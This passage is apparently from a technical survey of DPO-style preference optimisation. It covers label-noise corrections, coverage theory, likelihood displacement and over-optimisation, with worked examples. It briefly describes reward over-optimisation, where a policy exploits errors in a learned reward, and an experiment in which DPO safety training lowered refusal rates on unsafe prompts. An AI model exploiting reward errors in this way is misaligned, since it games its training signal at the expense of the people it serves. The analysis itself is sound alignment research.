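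Chowdhury and colleagues have a different aim. They assume that a known share ε of labels have been flipped at random, and they want to recover the loss that the unflipped labels would have given. Their robust DPO loss subtracts where conservative DPO adds:

[ (1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The average of this loss over the random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The two corrections have opposite effects. For example, suppose people prefer y_w 80% of the time, but 10% of the labels are then flipped, so only 74% of the recorded labels favour it. The clean preference has log-odds of 1.39.

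| Loss, with ε = 0.1 | Implicit reward gap, unlimited labels | Implicit reward gap, one label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1.05 | infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 0.81 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 1.39 | infinite |

Robust DPO removes the bias, whereas conservative DPO increases it. But on a single label, robust DPO is less stable than DPO because its gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 here. Its loss therefore goes to minus infinity as the gap grows. At a gap of 6, its gradient weight is about 50 times that of DPO.

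The theory of Chowdhury and colleagues avoids this problem by pooling information across labels. They assume a log-linear policy with d parameters and bound its error by a term of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for n labels. Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies the bound by 1.25, and flipping 40% multiplies it by 5. When n is much larger than d, labels on different pairs constrain the same parameters, so their errors can cancel. A language model with billions of weights and one label per pair is far from that situation. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless found robust DPO less sensitive to artificial label noise than DPO and conservative DPO, on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The loss has no limit of its own, but finite training probably supplied one in those runs.

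### What IPO leaves uncontrolled

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* presents IPO as always regularising the policy towards the reference. But IPO's loss restricts only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) notes that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged.

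Suppose the reference policy gives each of the two responses being compared a probability of 0.3, and all other responses a total of 0.4. With τ = 1, the policies (0.37, 0.23, 0.40) and (0.006, 0.004, 0.99) both meet IPO's target, apart from rounding, but their KL divergences from the reference are 0.02 and 0.86. Soft labels and reward distillation on the same pair also leave its total probability unconstrained, because they too set a target only for the ratio between the two responses. Jiang and colleagues instead add a term that trains the policy on the data used to build the reference model, so that the penalty also applies to responses outside the labelled pairs.

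## Responses that are missing from the preference data

The DPO loss, like IPO's, leaves the total probability of a labelled pair open. In *C-3DPO*, an early version of *C2-DPO*, Asadi and colleagues call the problem underspecified because each pair supplies one equation for two unknown probabilities. If each label counts as correct with probability 1 − ε, the loss on a pair is lowest when

π(y_w|x) = η π(y_l|x), where η = ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β) · π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)

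In the paper's example, ε = 1/11, β = 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the dispreferred one. The label odds are 10 and the reference ratio is 2, so the target ratio η is 20. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 have this ratio and raise both responses, while 0.004 and 0.0002 also have it but lower both. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which would give a ratio of 5.) The preferred response's probability can't exceed 20/21, but both probabilities can shrink towards zero at this ratio without changing the loss. Hard labels leave the same freedom, since a run that stops early ends at some finite ratio.

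Each solution is the exact RLHF optimum for some set of rewards. The policy with probabilities 0.4 and 0.02 is optimal if every other response has a reward 1.2 below that of y_l, and the policy with 0.004 and 0.0002 is optimal if every other response has a reward 1.6 above that of y_w. Lowering both probabilities is therefore correct when better responses exist, but we can't tell from labels on this pair whether they do. A reward model trained on the same labels also lacks this information, so it extrapolates the rewards of other responses.

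### Fixing the pair's total probability

Asadi and colleagues add a second equation, which requires φ(π(y_w|x)) + φ(π(y_l|x)) to keep its value under the reference policy, where φ is a monotonic function. One probability then has to rise while the other falls, and the label determines which. With φ(p) = p, the pair's total stays at 0.03, which gives 0.0286 and 0.0014 in the example. With φ(p) = log p, the product stays fixed instead, which gives 0.063 and 0.0032. The logarithmic version can be impossible to satisfy. At β = 0.1, the preferred response in this example would need a probability of 2,000. They only penalize violations during training, so the preferred response can still become less likely.

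The constraint also assumes that the preferred response deserves to gain probability, which is false if both responses are poor. Take the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1, but suppose labellers only ever compare the first two responses. All the policies below have the same, lowest possible DPO loss of 0.582:

| Policy | First | Second | Third | J |
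| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total of the compared pair fixed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Smallest KL divergence from π_ref | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| RLHF optimum for the true rewards | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Nothing on the third response | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Penalty on compared responses only | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reference policy has J = 0.70, so two of these policies are worse than no training. Holding the pair's total probability fixed avoids both, but leaves the best response at 0.20.

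Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. The logarithmic version did better against DPO than the version that fixes the total, and it scored higher on the MT-Bench chat benchmark than DPO and than three other remedies for falling probabilities. The comparison between versions is rough because all of them used the same penalty weight, although their penalties have different scales. They also report that the best models usually gave more probability to some responses outside the dataset. This fits the table, where the highest J requires moving probability to the response nobody compared.

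### A penalty that covers only the dataset

The last row of the table comes from a result by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They consider a problem that resembles RLHF, except that its penalty covers only S, the set of responses that the dataset contains for a prompt:

E[r(y)] − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with the sum over y in S

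This problem leads to the same DPO loss as the full RLHF objective, by their Lemma 1. Deriving DPO requires only the reward difference between two labelled responses. At an optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to the other must leave the objective unchanged, and this condition is the same whether or not the penalty includes responses outside S.

A policy can avoid the restricted penalty by moving probability to responses outside the dataset. Let r̂ be the highest reward among those responses, and suppose that no response in S has a higher one. The optimum then gives each response in S the probability

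π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − r̂)/β − 1)

which is at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. This is Lemma 2 for the KL penalty. The condition on r̂ is mild, because S often contains two responses and the alternatives number in the billions.

The lemmas show that the DPO loss cannot rule out such a policy, but they don't show that training reaches it. DPO is also no more likely to solve the restricted problem than the full one. In the table's example, when each response has its own score, gradient descent from the reference policy ends almost exactly at the first row. Models with shared weights can end up elsewhere, for reasons that depend on the gradient as well as the minimum.

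Pipano and colleagues generalise the penalty to Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f(t) = t log t gives KL. The implicit reward then becomes β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)). They put two conditions on f:

- **DPO-inducing.** The slope f′(t) must go to minus infinity as t approaches zero (assuming that this limit exists). Every response then keeps some probability at the optimum, which the derivation of the loss requires.
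- **Displacement-resistant.** The minimum of f must be at t = 1 or above. In the general form of Lemma 2, the location of the minimum replaces 1/e as the cap on labelled responses, so a minimum below 1 forces their probabilities down.

SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)², where t is the ratio π/π_ref. This function has its minimum at t = 1 and gives an implicit reward of β log(t)/t. This amounts to DPO with a β that grows as a response loses probability.

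SquaredPO's loss still supplies only one equation per pair, so it doesn't determine both responses' probabilities. At β = 1, an implicit reward gap of 1 is compatible with a preferred response at 100% of its reference probability and a dispreferred one at 57%, but also with 50% and 39%. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their second condition is necessary for preventing displacement and that they haven't proved it sufficient. SquaredPO also discourages large increases in the preferred response's probability, because log(t)/t, where t is the ratio of that probability to its reference value, peaks at t = 2.7 and then declines.

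When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for four epochs on summaries of Reddit posts, preferred responses lost probability on average under both DPO and SquaredPO, but much less under SquaredPO. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 36% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

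### Coverage conditions for DPO and RLHF

Coverage describes how far the data include responses that the trained policy might produce. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to argue that DPO needs better data than RLHF. They assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and define two conditions:

- **Global coverage:** for every policy π, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most some constant C for all responses. Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, C is the inverse of the smallest reference probability.
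- **Local coverage:** the ratio is at most some constant for every policy within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

Suppose DPO's implicit reward, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall in J is at most of order C√ε (Theorem 4.1). Without it, some policy with an equally accurate implicit reward has J = −∞ (Proposition 4.1).

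The counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives the third zero probability. If β = 0.1 and the implicit rewards of the first two responses are each 0.01 too low, both probabilities are e^(−0.1) times what they should be, so they sum to 0.905. The remaining 0.095 has to go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

Song and colleagues assume that RLHF's learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. The RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy then can't exceed 2R′/β, because a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. Local coverage within that divergence is enough to bound RLHF's shortfall.

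The gap between DPO and RLHF in this example depends on the assumption that rewards are bounded. According to the paper, RLHF would also fail here if its reward model gave the third response an infinite reward. The paper's reason for bounding rewards is that engineers usually clip or normalise them. But the DPO policy in the counterexample has an infinite implicit reward on the third response, so bounding implicit rewards would exclude that policy too. The KL penalty is also infinite only if the reference probability of the third response is exactly zero. If that probability were 10^(−20), the penalty on the response would still lower J substantially, by about 0.42 at β = 0.1.

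Local coverage is also only a small improvement over global coverage. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. If a 300-token response has a reference probability of e^(−150), a policy within that limit can still give it a probability of about 0.136. The local constant is therefore at least 2 × 10^64, compared with 10^65 for the global constant if no response is less likely. Bounded rewards give a tighter limit, because the exact RLHF policy can't raise any response's probability above its reference probability by a factor of more than exp(2R′/β), which is about 5 × 10^8 here. That factor is still too large for a useful numerical guarantee.

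Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO could actually return the policy in the counterexample. They add that full coverage is not enough either, because DPO lowers the expected reward in their three-response example even with a uniform reference policy. This result is compatible with Theorem 4.1, which assumes an accurate implicit reward. That assumption may fail when the policy class can't represent the true reward, however well the data cover the responses.

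### When training can extrapolate correctly

A model can learn something about responses that the preference data don't contain. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose feature vectors are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Rewards and log-probabilities are weighted sums of these features, and labellers compare only the first two responses. The paper sets the reward weights to (10, 1) and concludes that probability moves to the third response, but these weights make the first response the best. The conclusion holds if the weights are swapped, which makes the rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparing the first two responses then shows that the second feature's weight is 9 higher than the first's, which is enough to rank the third response highest. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, both DPO and RLHF raise the third response's probability from 33% to 99%, and both labelled responses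 lose probability.

An experiment with 100 responses, 16 features and labels on half the responses confirmed this pattern. DPO and an online reinforcement-learning method both made the best response, which had no labels, more likely, while preferred responses in the data became less likely.

In another test they removed the features, so a label on one response carried no information about any other. They report that DPO then raised the average probability of unlabelled responses, whose rewards could be arbitrarily bad. Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy with one score per response can't produce that result. Each step adds to one labelled score what it subtracts from another, so the average score doesn't change. The sum of the exponentials of these scores therefore can't fall below its starting value, and the unlabelled responses can't gain probability. The reported rise must depend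 on a different starting policy, optimiser or parameterisation.

### Out-of-distribution responses in practice

In Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) state that every policy RLHF can reach minimises the DPO loss, as do some policies it can't reach. Their example again has three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one label, which favours the first response over the second. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF can't give the third response any probability.

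The example depends on the reference policy giving the third response zero probability, a case that Rafailov and colleagues' equivalence theorem excludes. If that probability were one in a billion and the reward model scored the third response 2.2 higher than the first, RLHF at β = 0.1 would also make the third response nine times as likely as the first. No label prevents the reward model from assigning that score. With positive reference probabilities and unrestricted models, DPO and RLHF have the same set of solutions.

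Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment with eight prompts, eight responses and neural networks as the policy and reward model. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar errors on unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues attribute this to PPO's explicit KL penalty. The penalty alone can't explain the difference, because DPO implies the same penalty when optimisation is exact. Either the reward model's errors must have differed from DPO's, or PPO must have stopped short of the optimum.

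The larger experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety and helpfulness judgements. After fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions, Llama-2-7B gave safe answers 41.6% of the time, and DPO on the safety data raised this only to 55.4%. When DPO followed fine-tuning on the safe responses in SafeRLHF, the rate reached 71.8%. Bringing the reference policy closer to the data appears to help, but fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

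### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Even with an explicit penalty, a policy can exploit reward errors on rare responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain this with a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], averaged over responses from π

If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of e on the reference policy's responses, the error in π's expected reward is at most e√C(π). This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Suppose e = 0.01 and a policy moves 10% of its probability to one response that is rare under the reference policy, keeping the rest in proportion:

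| Reference probability of the response | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible error in expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^(−3) | 0.37 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 10^(−6) | 1.06 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10^(−12) | 2.44 | 10^10 | 1,000 |

Bounded rewards would cap the last figure, but the data would still contain less information about the response's reward as the response becomes rarer. The KL divergence would barely change, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty in the last row is only 0.24.

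Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which grows in proportion to C(π). The penalty applies pessimism, the principle in reinforcement learning on fixed datasets that a policy should get less credit for rewards that the data leave uncertain. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward β log t with β(t + log t), where t = π/π_ref as before. If the dispreferred response stays at its reference probability, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 multiplies the preferred response's probability by 22,000 under DPO and by 8.8 under χPO.

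The change gives χPO a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability, meaning that the number of labels it needs to do nearly as well as a given policy depends on that policy's own coverage coefficient. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data χPO can't do much worse than the reference policy. For methods without pessimism, guarantees typically depend on the worst coverage of any policy in the class. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this dependence for both DPO and PPO with log-linear policies, so the weakness of KL limits RLHF as well as DPO. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty can't achieve a single-policy guarantee.

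χPO's guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences with bounded rewards and pairs drawn from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability for general preferences. χPO also can't find good responses that the data barely cover. For example, a policy that always produces a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a coverage coefficient of a million. χPO's loss still fixes only one relation per pair. In Pipano and colleagues' restricted problem, this loss allows labelled responses to fall to 57% of their reference probability or less, compared with 37% or less for DPO.

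A simpler form of pessimism adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO to keep the probability of the reference policy's responses from falling. Huang and colleagues show that this gives a single-policy guarantee only if the policy class is convex, a condition that language models don't meet.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's responses get worse while its training objective continues to improve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it before DPO existed, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimised against these imperfect copies, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Optimising too hard against a copy can lower the original reward model's score, and the relationship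 between the amount of optimisation and that score varied smoothly with the size of the copy.

DPO can still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, at several KL budgets and in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. IPO's finite target for each pair evidently did not prevent it.

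Pipano and colleagues provide a more recent measurement. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained Llama model's summaries to those of the model before training:

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO deteriorates quickly after the first epoch, and both alternatives largely prevent this. But a model that learned nothing would score 50%, and no method scores above 52%. The results are therefore good evidence that SquaredPO prevents deterioration, but weak evidence that it improves summaries. They also don't separate the effect of missing coverage from that of hard labels, since both let the policy move further from the reference as training continues.

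### What new samples repair

If the policy drifts towards unlabelled responses during online or iterative DPO, those responses appear in the new pairs and get labelled. Suppose training has reached the last row of the earlier table, where the third response has a probability of 0.93. About 12% of pairs drawn from this policy compare the third response with one of the others. Accurate labels on those pairs supply the missing equation, so the loss on the old and new pairs combined has its minimum at π\*. A good response that the policy hardly ever produces would still go unlabelled.

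In Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiments, iterative DPO started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses and took its labels from a learned reward model:

| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

New samples closed the gap in safety, but the model became less helpful than with DPO on the fixed dataset and was still far less helpful than with PPO. On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO came closer to PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, and the rest were ties.

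Programming was harder for DPO. On the CodeContests benchmark, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and often produced meaningless code. Iterative DPO reached only 3.2%. On another programming benchmark, APPS, iterative DPO also did worse than supervised fine-tuning, even though test cases provided almost perfect labels. When the model found no correct solution to an APPS problem, the researchers used one from the dataset as the preferred response, so some of the data still came from outside the policy. These results, from 2024 training recipes, suggest that missing coverage was only part of DPO's difficulty with code.

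Whether iteration helps also depends on the quality of the labels. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO fell far behind offline DPO once 45% of the labels were flipped. Most of the decline came in the first round, which left a win rate of 24% against the starting model, and two more rounds reduced it to 17%. Even with clean labels, iterative DPO overtook offline DPO only in the third round.

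New responses sampled from the policy can help even without labels. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) runs DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own responses. Among policies with the same DPO loss, the penalty favours the one closest to the reference, as in the second row of the earlier table. HyPO therefore limits drift towards unlabelled responses, but its samples provide no information about which of those responses are good. When the labels do determine π\*, the extra penalty pulls the policy away from it.

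Song and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | DPO, win rate | HyPO, win rate | DPO, KL divergence | HyPO, KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and had a higher win rate, although the gain for the smaller model was less than twice the standard deviation between seeds. Its win rate was below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may therefore not fully explain the advantage of online RLHF, and that a separately learned reward function may generalise better.

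## Why training can lower the probability of preferred responses

DPO training often makes a model less likely to produce the responses that labellers preferred. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when the training loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses both fall. The log-probability of the dispreferred responses falls even further, so the gap between the two still widens, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

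The DPO loss allows the probability of a preferred response to fall because it constrains only the ratio of that probability to the rejected response's probability. But gradient descent doesn't lower the preferred response's probability when every response has its own separate score, so the explanation has to come from the training steps.

### Is the loss more sensitive to the dispreferred response?

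An early explanation comes from Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. Let x₁ = π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) and x₂ = π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x). The loss on one pair is then

L = −log[ x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β) ]

and its derivatives are

∂L/∂x₁ = −β x₂^β / [x₁(x₁^β + x₂^β)]

∂L/∂x₂ = β x₂^β / [x₂(x₁^β + x₂^β)]

Let x₁ be the preferred response's probability under the model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let x₂ be the same ratio for the dispreferred response. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to x₂ is larger in magnitude than the gradient with respect to x₁ by a factor of x₁/x₂. This factor is 1 at the start of training and grows as x₁ rises relative to x₂. Feng and colleagues, who ran no experiments, conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses much faster than to produce good ones.

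Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, build on the same derivatives. They describe three properties of DPO:

- **Drastic drop:** the probability of the dispreferred response changes much faster than that of the preferred one.
- **Degradation into response suppression:** as π(y_l|x) approaches zero, with β below 1, the derivative with respect to π(y_l|x) goes to infinity and the derivative with respect to π(y_w|x) goes to zero.
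- **Dispersion:** both responses eventually lose probability to responses outside the data. The argument for this one is informal and relies on the two responses sharing tokens.

The algebra is correct, but training adjusts a network's weights rather than adjusting its output probabilities directly. The asymmetry disappears when we measure in log-probabilities. The DPO gradient gives ∇log π(y_w|x) and ∇log π(y_l|x) the same weight with opposite signs, so the loss is always equally sensitive to both log-probabilities. The factor x₁/x₂ appears only because a fixed change in probability has a larger effect on the logarithm of a small probability. Subtracting 0.0005 from a probability of 0.001 halves it, while adding 0.0005 to a probability of 0.5 increases it by only 0.1%.

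### A single pair in a table

In a tabular policy, where a softmax turns separate scores into probabilities, a DPO step on one pair raises the score of y_w by some amount c and lowers that of y_l by c. For small c, the log-probabilities change by

Δ log π(y_w) = c(1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l))

Δ log π(y_l) = −c(1 + π(y_w) − π(y_l))

The step increases the probability of the preferred response, π(y_w), whenever it is below 1. Suppose the two responses had equal reference probabilities and now have probabilities of 0.4 for y_w and 0.01 for y_l. The loss is then 40 times as sensitive to the probability of y_l, but the step changes the probability of y_w about 18 times as much (by 0.244c, against 0.014c). The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities therefore don't predict which one will change more.

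Yan and colleagues tested their account on a small neural network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it, and two responses that never appeared in the data gained probability. The decline could not happen if the model had a separate score for each prompt-response pair, because a prompt's preferred response is never labeled as rejected for that prompt. It must therefore come from weights shared across prompts and responses.

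### When the two gradients point the same way

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition that covers any network. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the weights. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so

Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ C(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

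where C depends on the step size, β and how well the model already separates the pair. The preferred response loses probability when g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². In the tabular case, ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l works out to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), which is never negative. With shared weights it can be, as these invented gradients for a model with two weights show:

| g_w | g_l | Change in log π(y_w), divided by C | Change in log π(y_l), divided by C |
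| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | −1 | −3 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | +3 | +1 |

The gap widens by 2 in every row, so the loss is the same for all of them. Yuan and colleagues call the effect gradient entanglement. They point out that the last row is a problem too, because safety training that makes an unsafe response more likely has failed, even if the probability of a safe response rose more.

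They often found that the dispreferred response had the larger gradient, which makes the case in the second row more likely. When they trained Mistral 7B on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO lowered the log-probability of both responses.

### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

The gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses are most alike when the two responses share most of their text. Pal and colleagues, who proposed DPO-Positive (called DPOP in the AuxDPO experiments) in 2024, observed displacement on such pairs. Yuan and colleagues redo that analysis token by token for two responses that differ only in one token in the middle.

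1. **Before the difference**, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so the two gradients cancel.
2. **At the difference**, the two tokens compete in the same context, as in a table. The log-probability of the preferred one rises in proportion to 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l), with both probabilities now referring to single tokens. (The paper prints the signs of the two probabilities the wrong way round.)
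3. **After the difference**, the responses share tokens again but in different contexts. If the model is more confident about those tokens in the preferred response, their log-probability falls.

Updates to tokens that both responses share can outweigh the gain on the token where they differ. Suppose the model gives the next shared token a probability of 0.9 after the preferred text and 0.6 after the dispreferred text, with the remainder on one alternative, and that updates in one context carry over fully to the other. Training on the preferred response raises the shared token's score by 0.1, in units of the step size, and training on the dispreferred response lowers it by 0.4. Together, these updates lower the token's log-probability in the preferred response by 0.06. If the model already gives the differing token a probability of 0.9 and its rival 0.05, the gain there is only 0.15, so three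 such shared tokens are enough to lower the preferred response's log-probability overall.

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets, and the results matched this analysis's predictions. The probability of the preferred answer rose when answers were a single word. It fell when the label was followed by "sentiment", and fell further when the label was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement".

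DPO-Positive subtracts λ max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_w|x))) from the implicit reward gap inside the loss. This term is zero unless the preferred response falls below its reference probability. Below that probability, the response's log-probability has weight β + λ instead of β, so it recovers if g_w·g_l is less than (1 + λ/β)‖g_w‖². In the second row of the table, this requires λ > β. In the Mistral 7B experiment, preferred responses gained probability under DPO-Positive and three other methods that explicitly reward their likelihood.

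### Similar hidden embeddings

Shared text cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one-token answers. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, briefly fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single pair. The probabilities are averages over ten prompts, taken where the fall was largest:

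| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes" |

In the first row only the capitalisation changes, but in the others some of the probability goes to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement "catastrophic" when the responses that gain probability are much worse than the preferred one, and "benign" when they are as good. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and when they replaced DPO with IPO. An 8-billion-parameter model has ample capacity for one example, so displacement doesn't require a lack of capacity either.

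A language model computes a vector h, the hidden embedding, from the text so far. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector W_z, its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product W_z·h. If h is fixed and only the unembeddings train, a single pair behaves as in the table, and Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can't lose probability. If h also trains, a DPO step moves it along W_w − W_l, which changes the score of every token. Regrouping the terms of their Theorem 4, the log-probability of the preferred token changes in proportion to

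(1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)) ‖h‖² + (W_w − W̄)·(W_w − W_l)

where W̄ is the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The first term is the tabular one. The second can be negative.

Suppose one number represents how negative a word is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". If h starts at 0, the three words are equally likely and the first term is zero. Preferring "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, away from negativity. A step of 0.1 lowers the probability of "No" from 0.33 to 0.32, while "Never" falls to 0.29 and "Yes" rises to 0.39. "No" lies between the other two words, so moving away from "Never" favours "Yes" most.

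For longer responses, the theorem adds inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two responses. Razin and colleagues simplify these into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H_w and H_l as the sums of the hidden embeddings over each response's tokens, it is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and takes only one forward pass per example to compute.

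To test the score, they trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs taken from different percentiles of the score. Preferred responses lost more log-probability in the sets from higher percentiles, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring set. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had linked to displacement, did not predict it. When pairs were selected by edit distance, preferred responses gained log-probability in almost every set.

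The CHES score may predict displacement partly because it reflects response length. Almost all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so the score tends to be high when the dispreferred response is longer than the preferred one. If every token had the same hidden embedding, the score would depend only on the lengths of the two responses. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the score predicts displacement, but weaker evidence that similarity in meaning causes it.

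### Training to refuse that reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two responses from the model and labelled a refusal as better than compliance. A reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

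On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rate fell similarly on test prompts. Both models became more compliant even though no label ranked compliance above refusal. Training on most of the labels lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also raised them, but beyond that refusals fell again. Training on the full dataset with an added supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, although refusals rose less than with filtering. The filtering mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. Selecting pairs with exactly one refusal might therefore have worked about as well on this dataset, but filtering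 by CHES score doesn't require classifying the responses.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from the downward push on the dispreferred response. Lowering log π(y_l) by gradient descent in a softmax changes the score of each response y by c(π(y) − 1) if y is y_l and by cπ(y) otherwise. The most likely response gets the largest boost. Take four responses, A to D, with c = 1:

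| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| After pushing D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After DPO on C over D | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.003 |

Lowering D's probability frees less than 0.01, but A gains 0.10, most of it from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and suggest that it explains why preferred responses lose probability. The effect is strongest when the dispreferred response is already unlikely, as is often the case when another model wrote it.

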